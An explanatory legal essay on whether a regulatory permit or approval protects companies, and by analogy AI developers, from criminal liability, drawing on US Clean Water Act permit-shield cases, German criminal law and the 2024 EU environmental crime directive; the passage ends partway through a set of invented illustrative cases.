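# Does a regulatory permit protect AI developers from criminal liability?

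## What a permit does in a criminal case

A permit is an official decision that allows a named party to do something the law otherwise forbids or restricts. Licences, authorisations, certificates and type approvals are all permits, and governments issue them to chemical plants, aircraft makers and operators of driverless cars, among others. If a permit holder harms someone, a prosecutor may want to charge the company or its managers, and they may reply that the state had approved what they did. Whether that defence works depends mostly on the crime. A permit is an almost complete defence to a charge of operating without permission, but a much weaker one to a charge of killing someone.

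Suppose a government agency tests a new AI model and approves its release. Some months later, the model gives several people dangerously wrong advice about their medicines, and they die. A prosecutor investigates the company and the executives who decided to release the model, and the company's lawyers respond with a copy of the approval. How much does the approval protect the company and its executives? This example is hypothetical, but authorities in Florida and Shanghai have already pursued chatbot makers under criminal law.

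### What the prosecutor has to prove

Nearly all crimes combine a wrongful act with a blameworthy state of mind, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, begins with these two elements. In a homicide case, the prosecutor must also prove that the act caused the death. The act must also be unlawful, meaning that nothing else in the law authorised it. For example, a surgeon who cuts a patient open commits no crime because the law authorises surgery.

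In the AI case, the conduct could be an act, such as releasing the model, or a failure to act where the law imposed a duty, such as leaving the model online after reports of harm. Causation is harder to establish. The criminal-law scholar Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people and departments design, train, produce and monitor an AI system that a court may struggle to find the mistake that caused the harm.

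Fault, the mental element of a crime, has several levels. A person can intend a result or know that it will follow. At lower levels, a reckless person takes a known and unjustified risk, and a negligent person misses a risk they should have seen. Companies rarely intend to kill their customers, so prosecutors in dangerous-product cases tend to rely on recklessness and negligence, and they can still lose. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it alone to save money. The jury acquitted Ford.

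The law bases a company's criminal intent on the intent of people who act for it. In US federal courts, according to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, prosecutors must show that an employee or other agent committed the crime within the scope of their duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The company need not have profited, and it may be liable even if it had a written policy against the conduct. One appeals court upheld the conviction of Automated Medical Laboratories for the acts of a subsidiary's employee, although the company argued that he had acted out of personal ambition. The judges reasoned that his career depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with the Food and Drug Administration.

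Convicting the company does not convict its managers, who are each guilty only if they personally committed a crime with the required fault. The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to assess individuals separately and, except in extraordinary circumstances, not to let a corporate settlement release them from liability. The idea of corporate guilt remains controversial in some legal systems, because blame seems to require judgement and free will.

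A permit usually names the company, but if it makes the company's activity lawful, the activity is also lawful for the people who carry it out. If the permit is relevant only to fault, each defendant's own knowledge matters. The approval does little for an executive who knew that the agency had seen only the favorable test results, but it may greatly help a colleague who didn't know.

### Four uses of one permit

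On four occasions in August 1970, the Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation (PICCO) discharged waste containing iron, aluminium, chlorides, phosphates and sulfates from its plant into the Monongahela River without a permit. Federal prosecutors charged it under the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, a jury convicted it on all four counts, and the judge imposed the maximum fine of $2,500 on each. The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). With small changes, its facts illustrate the ways a permit can matter in a criminal case.

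A permit can remove an element of the offence. The 1899 Act banned discharging refuse into navigable water but let the Secretary of the Army permit particular deposits, so the crime was discharging without permission. Had PICCO held a permit and kept to its conditions, prosecutors would have had nothing to charge. The Clean Water Act, which took over this field in 1972, has a stronger version known as the permit shield, which treats compliance with the permit as compliance with the statute. The protection is narrow, though, because breaking a permit condition was itself an offence under the 1899 Act, and meeting a different official standard was no substitute for a permit. PICCO's discharge met Pennsylvania's water-quality standards, but the trial court held that this did not lessen its guilt, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Pennsylvania Indus. Chem.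 Corp* (1971). The company also pointed out that the government had no formal programme for issuing permits in August 1970, but the Supreme Court held that the ban applied whether or not the programme existed.

**Justifying the conduct.** A broader crime might prohibit unlawfully endangering a river by polluting it. PICCO's discharge threatens the fish, so it fits that description, but the company answers that the competent authority allowed it. Faure and Zhang (2011) write in *Environmental Criminal Law in China* that the conditions of a licence still have "a justificative effect" for crimes of this type. For a plant that obeys a sound permit, the result is the same as in the previous case. The distinction starts to matter when the harm goes beyond anything the agency had in mind. A justification rests on what the authority agreed to, so permission to put some chloride in the river would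 not justify poisoning a town.

**Evidence of due care.** Suppose people downstream drank the water and died, and the prosecutor charged negligent homicide. The definition of that crime does not mention permits, and Faure and Zhang note that in most legal systems the ordinary offences of injuring people apply even to a defendant who followed a licence. The permit would still help the defence. Negligence means falling short of reasonable care, and PICCO could use the permit to show that specialists had examined this concentration and thought it acceptable. The permit would be much weaker evidence if PICCO's own chemists had found otherwise and told the management.

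How much weight such evidence deserves is debatable. Sachoulidou expects official rules and private technical standards to support an AI developer's claim to have acted lawfully, and so to defeat a charge of negligence. Sachoulidou therefore worries about industry's part in writing them. Companies may favor cheap standards over careful ones. This defense rests on the doctrine of permissible risk, under which a society that allows a useful but dangerous activity also accepts the risk that remains after everyone has taken proper precautions. Sachoulidou argues that this tolerance needs re-examining once it is clear that the precautions do not work.

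A permit can support a reliance defence, which is a claim that the accused reasonably relied on an official statement that the conduct was lawful. PICCO used this defence. The Army Corps of Engineers, the agency in charge, had for years published regulations that treated the 1899 ban as covering only waste that obstructed shipping, and PICCO's waste did not obstruct shipping. The agency had the law wrong, but the Supreme Court held that PICCO should have had the chance to show that the regulations had "affirmatively misled" it, because the government may not, in fairness, prosecute people it has deprived of fair warning.

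The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether PICCO had in fact relied on the regulations and whether that reliance was reasonable. Two justices would have upheld the conviction because they thought a 1966 ruling had already made the law clear enough that nobody should have trusted the agency's reading. A permit is issued to a particular company, while a regulation is general, so a company whose permit later turns out to be legally defective has, if anything, a stronger argument that it relied on the government's assurance. It still has to show that it believed the permit was valid and had good reason to.

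### From breaking a rule to causing harm

Which of these uses is available depends on how the legislature has defined the crime. Michael Faure, an emeritus professor at Maastricht University, has classified environmental crimes on a scale for some three decades. The scale starts with administrative dependence, under which conduct is an environmental crime only if it also breaches a rule or decision of an administrative authority. It ends with the autonomous offence, which is defined by the harm or danger caused and can be committed even by someone who complies with a permit.

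European environmental criminal law at first depended largely on administrative rules. Faure (2017), in *The Development of Environmental Criminal Law in the EU*, gives the example of a 1971 Belgian water-protection act that required a licence for every discharge of waste water and punished anyone who violated the act or the orders made under it. Such laws punish what Faure calls abstract endangerment. Under them, PICCO would commit a crime if it exceeded its limit by a trace and no fish died, but not if it ruined the river while staying within the limit.

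For crimes of concrete endangerment, the prosecutor must prove both that an emission threatens the environment and that it was unlawful. A permit still protects the company, but a company can commit the crime even where no administrative rule covers its activity, because a court may find the emission unlawful on other grounds. Spain and Portugal both moved towards offences of this kind. Even a crime that requires serious harm can depend on a breach of administrative law. Article 338 of China's 1997 Penal Code, as Faure and Zhang described it, punished pollution accidents that caused heavy losses or casualties, but only if the polluter had acted "in violation of the regulations of the State".

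Autonomous offences remain rare. The classic example is section 330a of the German Criminal Code, on endangering life or health by releasing toxic substances. Complying with a licence is no defence to it, on the theory that the administrative rules never allowed that particular danger. Faure writes in *The EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024* (2024) that in most legal systems an operator who complied with a permit cannot incur criminal liability. This is consistent with the point about injury offences only if the two kinds of crime are kept separate. The permit protects against environmental charges, but the general law of homicide and bodily harm still applies.

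Di Landro's *Must environmental criminal law always be dependent on administrative law?* gives several good reasons for this dependence. Agencies have technical knowledge that judges lack. Someone also has to weigh clean rivers against jobs, housing and industry case by case. Operators know exactly what to do when limits are fixed in advance, which matters especially in criminal law because the legality principle requires the law to define a crime clearly before anyone commits it. A manager imprisoned despite complying with every limit in the permit could fairly object.

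The case for autonomous offences starts from the fact that agencies make mistakes. Di Landro points out that a dependent system punishes harmless breaches but not harmful conduct that obeys the rules, and that limits that look technical may conceal political choices about how much pollution to accept in exchange for production. There is also the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it supervises. Faure and Zhang describe capture as collusion, but it can happen without a bribe or secret deal, because officials who depend on a firm for information, or hope to work there one day, can come to share its views. If criminal liability depends entirely on the agency's decisions, a captured agency in effect decides what counts as a crime for the firms that captured it.

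Faure and Zhang want to combine all the types, with modest penalties for breaking rules, more serious crimes of unlawful endangerment, and a narrow independent crime for pollution that seriously endangers human life or health. They concede that judges who look past the permit have no fixed method for proving pollution, and suggest safeguards such as the accused's right to a countercheck. A 2024 European Union directive removes a permit's protection if the permit is in manifest breach of the substantive law, meaning that it obviously and substantially conflicts with that law. In *The Creation of an Autonomous Environmental Crime* (2024), Faure welcomes this as revolutionary, but Close (2024) reads the directive as keeping administrative dependence.

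### Where AI differs from a factory

Among areas of law with a long record, environmental law is the closest to AI because it deals with useful activities that governments license under technical standards and whose harm is spread thinly over many people. For half a century, courts have been deciding environmental cases in which a permit holder followed the permit and still caused harm.

The comparison is imperfect because a plant manager can measure what the plant discharges, while generative models may respond differently to the same input and may show abilities that surprise their makers, which makes causation and fault harder to prove. Sachoulidou would rather accept a gap in responsibility than convict people for events they could not foresee. But unpredictability also weakens the permit as a defence. An agency that could not foresee a failure can hardly have weighed and allowed it,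 so the defence loses its best argument, that experts had considered this exact risk. A developer may also update a model after the agency has approved it, which is one reason Sachoulidou suggests a duty to keep monitoring systems after sale.

Waste harms people directly, whereas a model often does so through a user who has decided to commit a crime. The developer is then at most an accomplice, and US law generally requires proof that an accomplice meant the crime to succeed. Federal prosecutors faced this requirement when they charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had just asked to hear from two Drug Enforcement Administration agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and, according to Just Security, had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.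 Prosecutors gave no reason for the dismissal, so it proves little about the law, but it suggests that a regulator's own behaviour can cause problems for prosecutors even without a permit.

AI law also lacks the detailed numerical limits found in pollution law, and in some places no statute forbids releasing a model without approval. There, an approval can serve only as evidence of care or as the basis of a reliance defence, because releasing the model without one is not an offence. Scholars disagree about which gap to fill. The opening chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge's *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024) favours strict licensing of self-learning robots and civil compensation rather than punishing people merely for developing and selling them, though it accepts that punishment might be reasonable when such robots first reach the market. Sachoulidou considers a new endangerment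 offence of releasing a system with unlimited learning abilities and without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove causation, but the offence could stall useful research and criminalise too much.

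## The US Clean Water Act: when a permit bars prosecution

The best-known permit shield in US law is in the Clean Water Act. The Act prohibits discharging pollutants from a pipe, ditch or similar source into the country's waters without authorisation, usually a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or from a state agency that runs the programme in its place. A permit lasts at most five years, during which its holder has a defence against civil and criminal enforcement. Most of the litigation has been about which discharges the defence covers.

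### The wording of the shield

Under section 1342(k) in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, compliance with a permit "shall be deemed compliance, for purposes of sections 1319 and 1365 of this title", with five other sections of the Act, including the general ban on discharges. The protection therefore applies to lawsuits by private citizens, which section 1365 allows, and to government enforcement under section 1319, which includes criminal penalties in subsection (c). A negligent violation can bring up to a year in prison and a knowing one up to three years, or up to fifteen if the offender knows that the violation puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

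All of these crimes require a violation of the Act or of a permit, which makes them a nearly pure example of administrative dependence. Congress applied the permit shield to all of section 1319, including the criminal penalties in subsection (c), so a plant manager who stays within the permit commits no crime under that subsection, even if the manager knows that the discharge is killing fish.

Congress made one exception to the shield, for standards set under section 1317 for toxic pollutants that injure human health. A plant must meet those standards even if its permit is laxer. The EPA's regulation, which J. J. Keller reproduces, also excludes standards for sewage sludge and allows an agency to change or end a permit during its term for cause. The toxic exception applies only where the EPA has set a standard. Part 129 of the federal environmental regulations sets standards for six pollutants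 or groups of pollutants, including DDT and PCBs. Selenium, which can kill aquatic life, is on the Act's list of toxic pollutants but has no standard in Part 129, so coal companies that discharged it could still try to use the shield.

### Pollutants that are not in the permit

Factory waste water may contain hundreds of substances, and a permit limits only some of them. In 1982 Eastman Kodak, which made photographic supplies in Rochester, New York, submitted estimates to the state for 164 substances in its discharges. The permit that followed set limits for about 25. In 1991 an environmental group, the Atlantic States Legal Foundation, sued Kodak over discharges of chemicals not in the permit, which by the group's count came to more than 290,000 pounds in 1990. The group argued that a permit is a list of what the holder may discharge and that everything else remains illegal.

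In *Atlantic States Legal Foundation v. Eastman Kodak* (1993), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this reading. It held that a permit limits the most harmful pollutants and that disclosure rules control the rest. A permit holder may discharge an unlisted pollutant if it reports as required and obeys any limit the agency later sets. Much of the court's reasoning was practical. An EPA official had warned in 1976 that, under the stricter reading, anyone who wanted to harass a company could keep analysing its waste until they found an unlisted substance. The foundation's lawyers could not explain why water, itself a chemical, would not count. The court also relied on a 1977 Supreme Court opinion, which had described the shield as sparing permit holders from having to argue in court about whether their permits were strict enough. The EPA had acknowledged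 in 1980 that, under the looser reading, a company might discharge a large amount of a pollutant its permit did not limit and face no enforcement as long as it had given the required notice.

Eight years later, the Fourth Circuit read the shield more narrowly in *Piney Preservation Assoc v. Comm's of Carroll County* (2001), usually known as Piney Run. Carroll County, Maryland, ran a sewage plant that released warm water into Piney Run, a protected trout stream. Heat is a pollutant under the Act, but the plant's permit had no limit for it. The trial judge counted 290 violations and imposed $400,000 in civil penalties. The Fourth Circuit threw out that judgment but rejected the county's argument that the shield covers everything a permit leaves out. Under its two-part test, the holder must comply with the permit's terms and the Act's disclosure requirements, and the agency must have reasonably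 contemplated the discharge when it issued the permit. The county passed both parts.

The second part follows because an agency can decide whether a discharge is dangerous enough to need a limit only if it knows, or could be expected to know, that the discharge will happen. If the agency knows and sets no limit, its inaction counts as a decision.

### Two coal mines, two results

A dispute over selenium challenged the test. A & G Coal ran a surface mine in Wise County, Virginia, and obtained a permit in 2010. The application instructions called for a selenium analysis, but the company did not supply one or indicate anywhere in its application whether it believed selenium was present. Environmental groups then found selenium in water from two of the mine's ponds, and the company's own sampling confirmed it.

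In *Southern Appalachian Mountain v. A & G Coal Corporation* (2014), the Fourth Circuit rejected the company's argument that it had to disclose selenium only if it knew, or had reason to believe, that selenium was present. The company said it had not known. The regulation requires an applicant to "indicate whether" it knows or has reason to believe that a listed pollutant is present, so the applicant must find out and answer either way. The judges thought the company's reading would encourage wilful blindness, because applicants who looked less would have less to report. They also placed the burden of proving the defence on the company. The two federal lists at issue contain 125 pollutants or groups of pollutants, although industry groups had warned of endless disclosure. Selenium is one of fifteen on the shorter list.

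ICG Hazard ran a surface mine in Leslie County, Kentucky, under a general permit, which covers a category of dischargers in an area. The permit set no limit for selenium, but the state agency knew that mines in the region might release it and required each mine to take one sample during the permit's five years. ICG's sample exceeded the state's short-term limit of 20 micrograms per litre. The Sierra Club sued, and in *Sierra Club v. ICG Hazard, LLC* (2015), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges held that the shield applied because ICG had supplied the required sample and the agency had considered selenium and chosen to monitor it instead of limiting it.

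ICG won because the agency knew about the selenium, and A & G lost because it had not made the required disclosure. The amount of selenium did not explain the difference. Nobody disputed that ICG had exceeded Kentucky's standards, while the judges in the A & G case did not decide whether that company had exceeded Virginia's. Judge Gilbert Merritt, dissenting in the Kentucky case, thought it made no sense to protect ICG when selenium was already so clearly regulated. He argued that Kentucky's agency had no power to openly approve selenium above the legal limits, so judges should not infer such an approval from the lack of a limit in the permit.

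Merritt's objection has gained some force since then. The Piney Run and ICG courts adopted the test largely because the Supreme Court's *Chevron* doctrine required them to defer to the EPA's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024. It left earlier rulings based on the doctrine in place, but an appeals court that has never considered the shield could now interpret section 1342(k) without deferring to the EPA.

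### A plant that disclosed zinc but not arsenic

These were all civil suits by private groups, but Congress defined the shield for civil and criminal enforcement in the same sentence, so the same limits should apply in a prosecution. Suppose a smelter's managers apply for a permit. They report zinc, with measurements, but do not mention arsenic, though both are on the list of fifteen. The agency issues a permit with limits for copper and lead and none for zinc or arsenic. Two years later, an inspector finds all four in the river.

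Whether the copper and lead discharges are lawful depends on whether the smelter kept to its permit limits. The zinc discharges are lawful under the Act even though the permit does not list zinc, because the managers disclosed them and the agency had the figures when it decided not to set a limit. If the zinc has harmed the river, the agency can add a limit, but a prosecutor cannot charge the company under the Act for the earlier discharges.

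The permit shield does not cover the arsenic, so the company discharged it without a permit. The company is civilly liable without any proof of fault, but criminal liability depends on what the managers knew. If the smelter's chemist measured arsenic and a manager deleted the figure from the application, the manager knowingly discharged it and probably also made a false statement. If nobody ran the test that the application form required, a prosecutor could argue negligence. If the managers tested honestly and found nothing, and the arsenic arrived later in a shipment of unusual ore, a criminal charge would be hard to sustain, though the company might still owe civil penalties.

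A permit does not protect a company that disclosed its discharges only vaguely. A pulp mill in Ketchikan, Alaska, told the EPA that it would discharge filter backwash and waste water from bleaching, but did not mention the cooking acid it also released. It later argued that its general description of the operation had covered the acid. The EPA's appeals board rejected this argument in 1998 because nothing in the application would have alerted officials to the acid. If a US scheme for approving AI models adopted the same test, a developer's protection would depend on which test results it had given the agency, and a general description of the model would not be enough.

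### San Francisco and the value of the shield

The Supreme Court considered the value of the permit shield in *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and rainwater together, and heavy rain can push untreated sewage into the Pacific. In 2019 regulators added two conditions to its permit. One banned any discharge that contributed to a violation of water quality standards in the receiving water, and the other banned any discharge that created pollution or nuisance as defined by California law. Neither condition specified what the city had to do, so the city could follow every specific instruction in the permit and still be in breach if the water fell below standard.

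Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a majority of five on this point, held that the EPA could not impose such "end-result" conditions. Much of the opinion concerns the statute's wording and history, but one of its arguments relies on the shield. Each violation can cost up to $25,000 a day, even if accidental, and a separate suit over the city's other plant sought $10 billion in penalties. Knowing or negligent violators may also face prosecution. Alito therefore called the shield "invaluable" and wrote that a discharger who meets every condition "can rest assured that it will not be penalized". That assurance would mean very little if an agency could add a condition making the permit holder responsible for the state of the whole sea.

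Justice Amy Coney Barrett and three colleagues dissented on this point, arguing that a city could challenge an unreasonable condition in court and that agencies might take longer to issue permits without conditions of this kind. Alito answered that liability could reach astronomical sums before a challenge ended. He also wrote that the ruling should do no harm to water quality "if the EPA does its work". That work is demanding, because the agency must now determine in advance what each plant has to do. If it gets this wrong, the plant is protected even though water quality declines.

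Later decisions have been about what regulators must put in permits. In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals allowed the state to renew a permit without a clause against contributing to violations of water quality standards. The court drew on the San Francisco ruling, according to Stoel Rives' *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits*. In August 2026 the EPA's appeals board sent back a permit for the sewage plant in Manchester, New Hampshire, because regional officials had refused to assess its discharges of PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. K&L Gates' account of the decision in *There Is "Reasonable Potential" To See PFAS in Your Next NPDES Permit* (2026) shows that the board was not ruling on the shield. But under the Piney Run test, a plant may be able to lawfully discharge a pollutant that officials know about and do not limit, so a duty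 to assess the pollutant also affects how much the shield protects.

### Crimes the shield leaves open

A permit does not protect a holder who violates it. Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage plant near Honolulu. On about forty occasions in 1988 and 1989, mostly at night, workers under them pumped sludge directly into the ocean. The two men said they had believed the permit allowed it. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld their convictions. The Act punishes anyone who "knowingly" violates a permit, and the judges held that prosecutors had to prove the managers knew they were discharging the sludge, but not that they knew this broke the permit.

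Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that permits can be long and ambiguous and that the ruling would make felons of people who misread them in good faith. This is a serious objection, because a permit shield is supposed to offer certainty, but under this ruling a manager who misunderstands the permit bears the whole risk. Courts have been more lenient about mistakes of fact. In 1996 the Fifth Circuit reversed the conviction of Attique Ahmad, a Texas gas station owner who had pumped gasoline into the drains and said he thought it was water.

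The permit shield does not cover lying to the agency, which is a separate crime. Section 1319(c)(4) provides up to two years in prison for knowingly making a false material statement in a permit application or report, or for tampering with a monitoring device. The list of sections in 1342(k) omits section 1318, which covers monitoring and reporting, so a company can meet every discharge limit and still commit a crime by falsifying its records.

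Under the U.S. Code, an agency may end a permit that the holder obtained by misrepresentation or by failing to disclose all the relevant facts. Under the Piney Run test, a court can find that the permit never covered an undisclosed discharge, even if the agency has not ended the permit. German and EU criminal law instead treat some permits obtained by fraud as if they did not exist.

### Other statutes and the Illinois workers

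The words "for purposes of sections 1319 and 1365" also limit the shield to the Act's own enforcement provisions, so it does not cover a state's law of homicide or battery. In ICG Hazard, the court held that the shield also blocked the Sierra Club's claims under the Surface Mining Act. It did so because that statute forbids any reading of it that would supersede the Clean Water Act, and because the Sierra Club was relying on essentially the same water standards and the same discharges. Ordinary criminal law has no such clause, and a battery charge does not depend on water standards.

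The leading case on whether federal safety regulation displaces state criminal law is the Illinois prosecution of Chicago Magnet Wire, a wire-coating company. Cook County prosecutors charged the company and several of its managers with aggravated battery and reckless conduct, alleging that they had made dozens of workers ill by exposing them to toxic substances. The defendants argued that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act governed workplace chemical exposure and left no room for state charges. Two lower courts agreed and dismissed the case.

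The Illinois Supreme Court reinstated the prosecution in *People v. Chicago Magnet Wire Corp.* (1989). The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act contains a clause that preserves state law on employers' liabilities for workplace injuries. The court read the federal standards as a minimum and found no sign that Congress had wanted a statute meant to protect workers to protect employers from prosecution for injuring them. The highest courts of Michigan and New York reached the same result within about two years.

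The ruling decided only that the prosecution could go ahead. The defendants' guilt was a matter for trial, where an employer could still cite compliance with federal exposure limits as evidence that it had taken care. An individual permit would not have stopped the prosecution, because the charges survived on the ground that Congress had not displaced state criminal law. Congress could displace it in another field, so whether federal approval of an AI model blocked state charges would depend first on the wording of the federal statute.

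### How far fair notice goes

The best argument for a permit shield is fair notice. A company has to decide today how much to discharge, without knowing how a jury will judge that discharge in ten years.

Where no statute provides a shield, the main authority for this argument is *PICCO* (1973), in which the Army Corps of Engineers had misread the 1899 ban on refuse. The ruling built on two earlier cases. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission told witnesses they could refuse to answer questions, and Ohio then convicted them for doing so. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police officials allowed protesters to demonstrate across the street from a courthouse, and the state then prosecuted their leader for demonstrating too near it. In both cases the Court reversed the convictions on grounds of fairness. In all three cases the officials had the law wrong or had no power to change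 it, but this did not defeat the defence.

This weakens Judge Merritt's argument in the ICG case, at least as applied to a criminal charge. Kentucky's agency may have lacked the power to allow so much selenium, but the Corps also lacked the power to narrow the 1899 Act. But ICG would have had trouble with a reliance defence, because the Corps had published its reading of the law, whereas Kentucky's agency had only set no limit. That is weak evidence that anyone was "affirmatively misled", the standard the Court used in 1973. The shield therefore protects ICG where fair notice alone might not.

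The shield is also broader because, unlike a reliance defence, it does not depend on what the accused believed. Under section 1342(k), a manager who thinks the permit is dangerously lax, and has the data to prove it, can still discharge the full amount it allows, as long as the application was complete. The rule goes this far to give companies certainty. If they could lose the shield by doubting their permits, prosecutors would search internal emails for doubts, and managers would learn not to write them down. That is a reasonable argument for a simple rule, but it has little to do with fairness to a manager who was never misled.

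Fair notice is also a much weaker defense for someone charged with hurting people. Chicago Magnet Wire could point to federal exposure limits, but no regulator had told the company it could knowingly make its workers ill. The 1973 ruling does not help a company that knew of a danger the official had never been told about.

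## German and EU law: permits obtained by fraud or issued against the law

Under the US Clean Water Act, a company that hides a pollutant from the agency loses protection for that pollutant but can keep the rest of its permit. German criminal law treats the whole permit as if it did not exist when a company obtained it by deceit. Since 2024, EU law has also required member states to disregard some permits that companies obtained honestly, because the authority should never have issued them.

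### Water, air and poison in the German Criminal Code

Under section 324 of the German Criminal Code, anyone who pollutes a body of water or otherwise worsens its quality without authority faces up to five years in prison. Any reduction in water quality is enough under the current law, and prosecutors need not show concrete harm, according to the German government's bill to reform these offences (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts*, 2026). Many factories that discharge waste water would therefore be committing a crime if they had no permit. The permit gives them the authority to discharge and so justifies the act.

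By contrast, section 325, on air pollution, applies only to people who pollute the air in breach of administrative duties, which can come from environmental regulations, official orders or permit conditions. The prosecutor has to identify a particular duty that the operator broke. If the operator kept to the permit and the regulations, an element of the crime is missing, however bad the air is. The difference matters most for a company whose activity no rule covers. It can be guilty if it pollutes a river, because it acts without authority, but not under section 325 if it pollutes the air, because it has broken no duty.

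In both cases, a holder who obeys the permit is protected from criminal liability. Petzsche and Bohn (2026) object in *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht* that the holder then has no reason to do better than the permit's conditions require.

Section 330a, the autonomous offence mentioned earlier, punishes anyone who releases substances that contain or can produce poisons and thereby puts another person in danger of death or serious injury, or endangers the health of a large number of people. The usual sentence is one to ten years. Unlike sections 324 and 325, section 330a mentions neither authority nor administrative duties. Suppose a smelter emits arsenic within its permitted limits, and doctors find dangerous levels in children who live next door. Section 325 does not apply, but section 330a may. Prosecutors would have to prove that arsenic from this smelter put a person in danger of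 serious illness and that the managers were at least negligent about that danger, which is much harder than comparing a measurement with a limit. The justice ministry's first draft of the reform proposed changes to every environmental section of the Code except section 330a.

### Unlawful permits that stay in force

Under German administrative law, an unlawful permit can still have effect. A permit takes effect when the authority notifies the holder and remains in effect until it expires, the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it, even if the official who signed it misread the law. However, under section 44 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a permit is generally void from the start if it has a particularly serious and obvious error. Criminal courts apply the same rules, and a void permit gives no protection against prosecution, according to the Ecologic Institute, an environmental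 think tank in Berlin.

Suppose an official copies a figure from the wrong column of a table and issues a permit for a factory to discharge twice the legal limit of copper. The permit is unlawful, and the authority can withdraw it. Until it does, a manager who discharges the permitted amount commits no crime under section 324.

The main reason for this rule is that the state should not allow something through one office and prosecute it through another. Without the rule, a manager would also have to check the authority's legal work before relying on a permit, and a criminal court would have to decide again how much copper can safely enter the river. However, people downstream suffer the same harm whether or not the official made a mistake. They can challenge the permit in an administrative court, but may not learn of the mistake for years.

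### Permits gained by threats, bribes or lies

Since 1994, section 330d of the Criminal Code has contained what German lawyers call the abuse clause. It treats anyone acting under a permit that the holder obtained by threat, bribery or collusion, or by false or incomplete statements, as acting without a permit. Collusion means that the applicant and the official knowingly work together to grant something the law forbids, with or without a payment.

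The clause is needed because, in administrative law, a permit obtained by deception normally remains in force until the authority withdraws it. A manager can therefore hold a permit that an administrative court would treat as valid but that gives no protection in a criminal court.

The German clause can remove more of a permit's protection than the American rule. In Germany, the smelter managers in the earlier example, who hid their arsenic, could lose protection for every discharge if they obtained the permit by leaving the arsenic out. But the clause covers permits obtained by deceit, so an honest omission leaves the permit intact. Under the American rule, A & G Coal lost its shield for selenium in Virginia even though it said it had not known that selenium was present.

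According to the Ecologic Institute, the clause does not apply to the environmental offences that Germany keeps in specialised statutes outside the Criminal Code. It also does not cover a permit that an honest applicant received from an authority that ignored the law. Such a permit protects its holder from criminal liability unless the error makes it void.

German law has no criminal penalties for companies, only regulatory fines. A company generally incurs a fine when a person in a leading position commits an offence, so a permit that protects the managers usually protects the company too.

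### What the EU changed in 2024

The EU's first directive on environmental crime, adopted in 2008, required member states to criminalise nine kinds of conduct, but only if the conduct was unlawful. Conduct was unlawful if it broke EU environmental legislation on a fixed list, or a national law or official decision implementing that legislation. As *The Creation of an Autonomous Environmental Crime* explains, a company that met its permit conditions therefore could not be criminally liable under the directive.

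*Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024) replaced it with a longer list of offences and a wider definition of unlawfulness. Article 3(1) still requires a breach of EU environmental law, or of national rules or decisions that implement it. It adds that conduct is unlawful even under a permit if the holder obtained the permit "fraudulently or by corruption, extortion or coercion", or if the permit is "in manifest breach of relevant substantive legal requirements".

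Even without the permit's protection, a defendant can be convicted only if the prosecutor proves one of the listed offences, such as a discharge that kills or seriously injures someone, substantially damages the water, or is likely to do so. The prosecutor must also prove intent or, for most of the offences, at least serious negligence. If the offender acted intentionally and someone dies, the most serious offences must carry a maximum sentence of at least ten years. For companies, the maximum fine for most offences must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

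The European Commission's proposal of December 2021 did not include the manifest-breach exception. Faure attributes the exception to debate in the European Parliament and later negotiations between the EU institutions. Members of the Parliament wanted a way to hold an operator liable in exceptional cases even if it had followed its permit. Pereira (2024) reports in *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* that the Parliament settled its position in spring 2023 and negotiators agreed on a text that November. In February 2024 the Parliament approved it by 499 votes to 100, with 23 abstentions. Germany abstained in the Council, where the national governments vote. Denmark and Ireland have opted out of this area of EU law and remain bound by the 2008 directive.

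Recital 10, part of the explanatory introduction to the directive, narrows the exception to "obvious and substantial" breaches of the law, which excludes procedural errors and faults in minor elements of the permit. *The Revised EU Environmental Crime Directive* points out that the recital also leaves the duty to issue lawful permits with the authorities. The directive therefore does not require every company to audit its own permit. But a company with a lawful permit must still meet all the permit's conditions and any other legal duties that the permit does not cover.

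### A lie, an illegal renewal and a missed notice

Three invented cases show where the line runs. In each of them the company stays within its permit and fish die.

A metal-plating works applies to discharge zinc into a small river. Its consultant finds that in dry summers the river carries too little water to dilute the zinc, and the manager removes the page with this finding before sending the report to the authority. The official who issued the permit later testifies that the page would have led to a lower limit. The works obtained the permit by fraud, and in Germany the abuse clause would also apply. The manager knew about the danger, so intent is not difficult to prove once investigators have the original report.

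In the second case, the authority issues an unlawful permit without being deceived. A chemical plant has made chlorine for decades with mercury electrodes, a process that EU law has banned since December 2017. When its permit expires, the authority renews it with the mercury process included because the plant is the largest employer in town. The company's lawyer tells the plant manager that the renewal contradicts the ban, but the manager keeps the process running, and mercury builds up in the river. The breach is obvious when the permit is compared with the EU regulation, and it is substantial because the ban exists to stop this use of mercury. Under the directive, the permit should not protect the manager.

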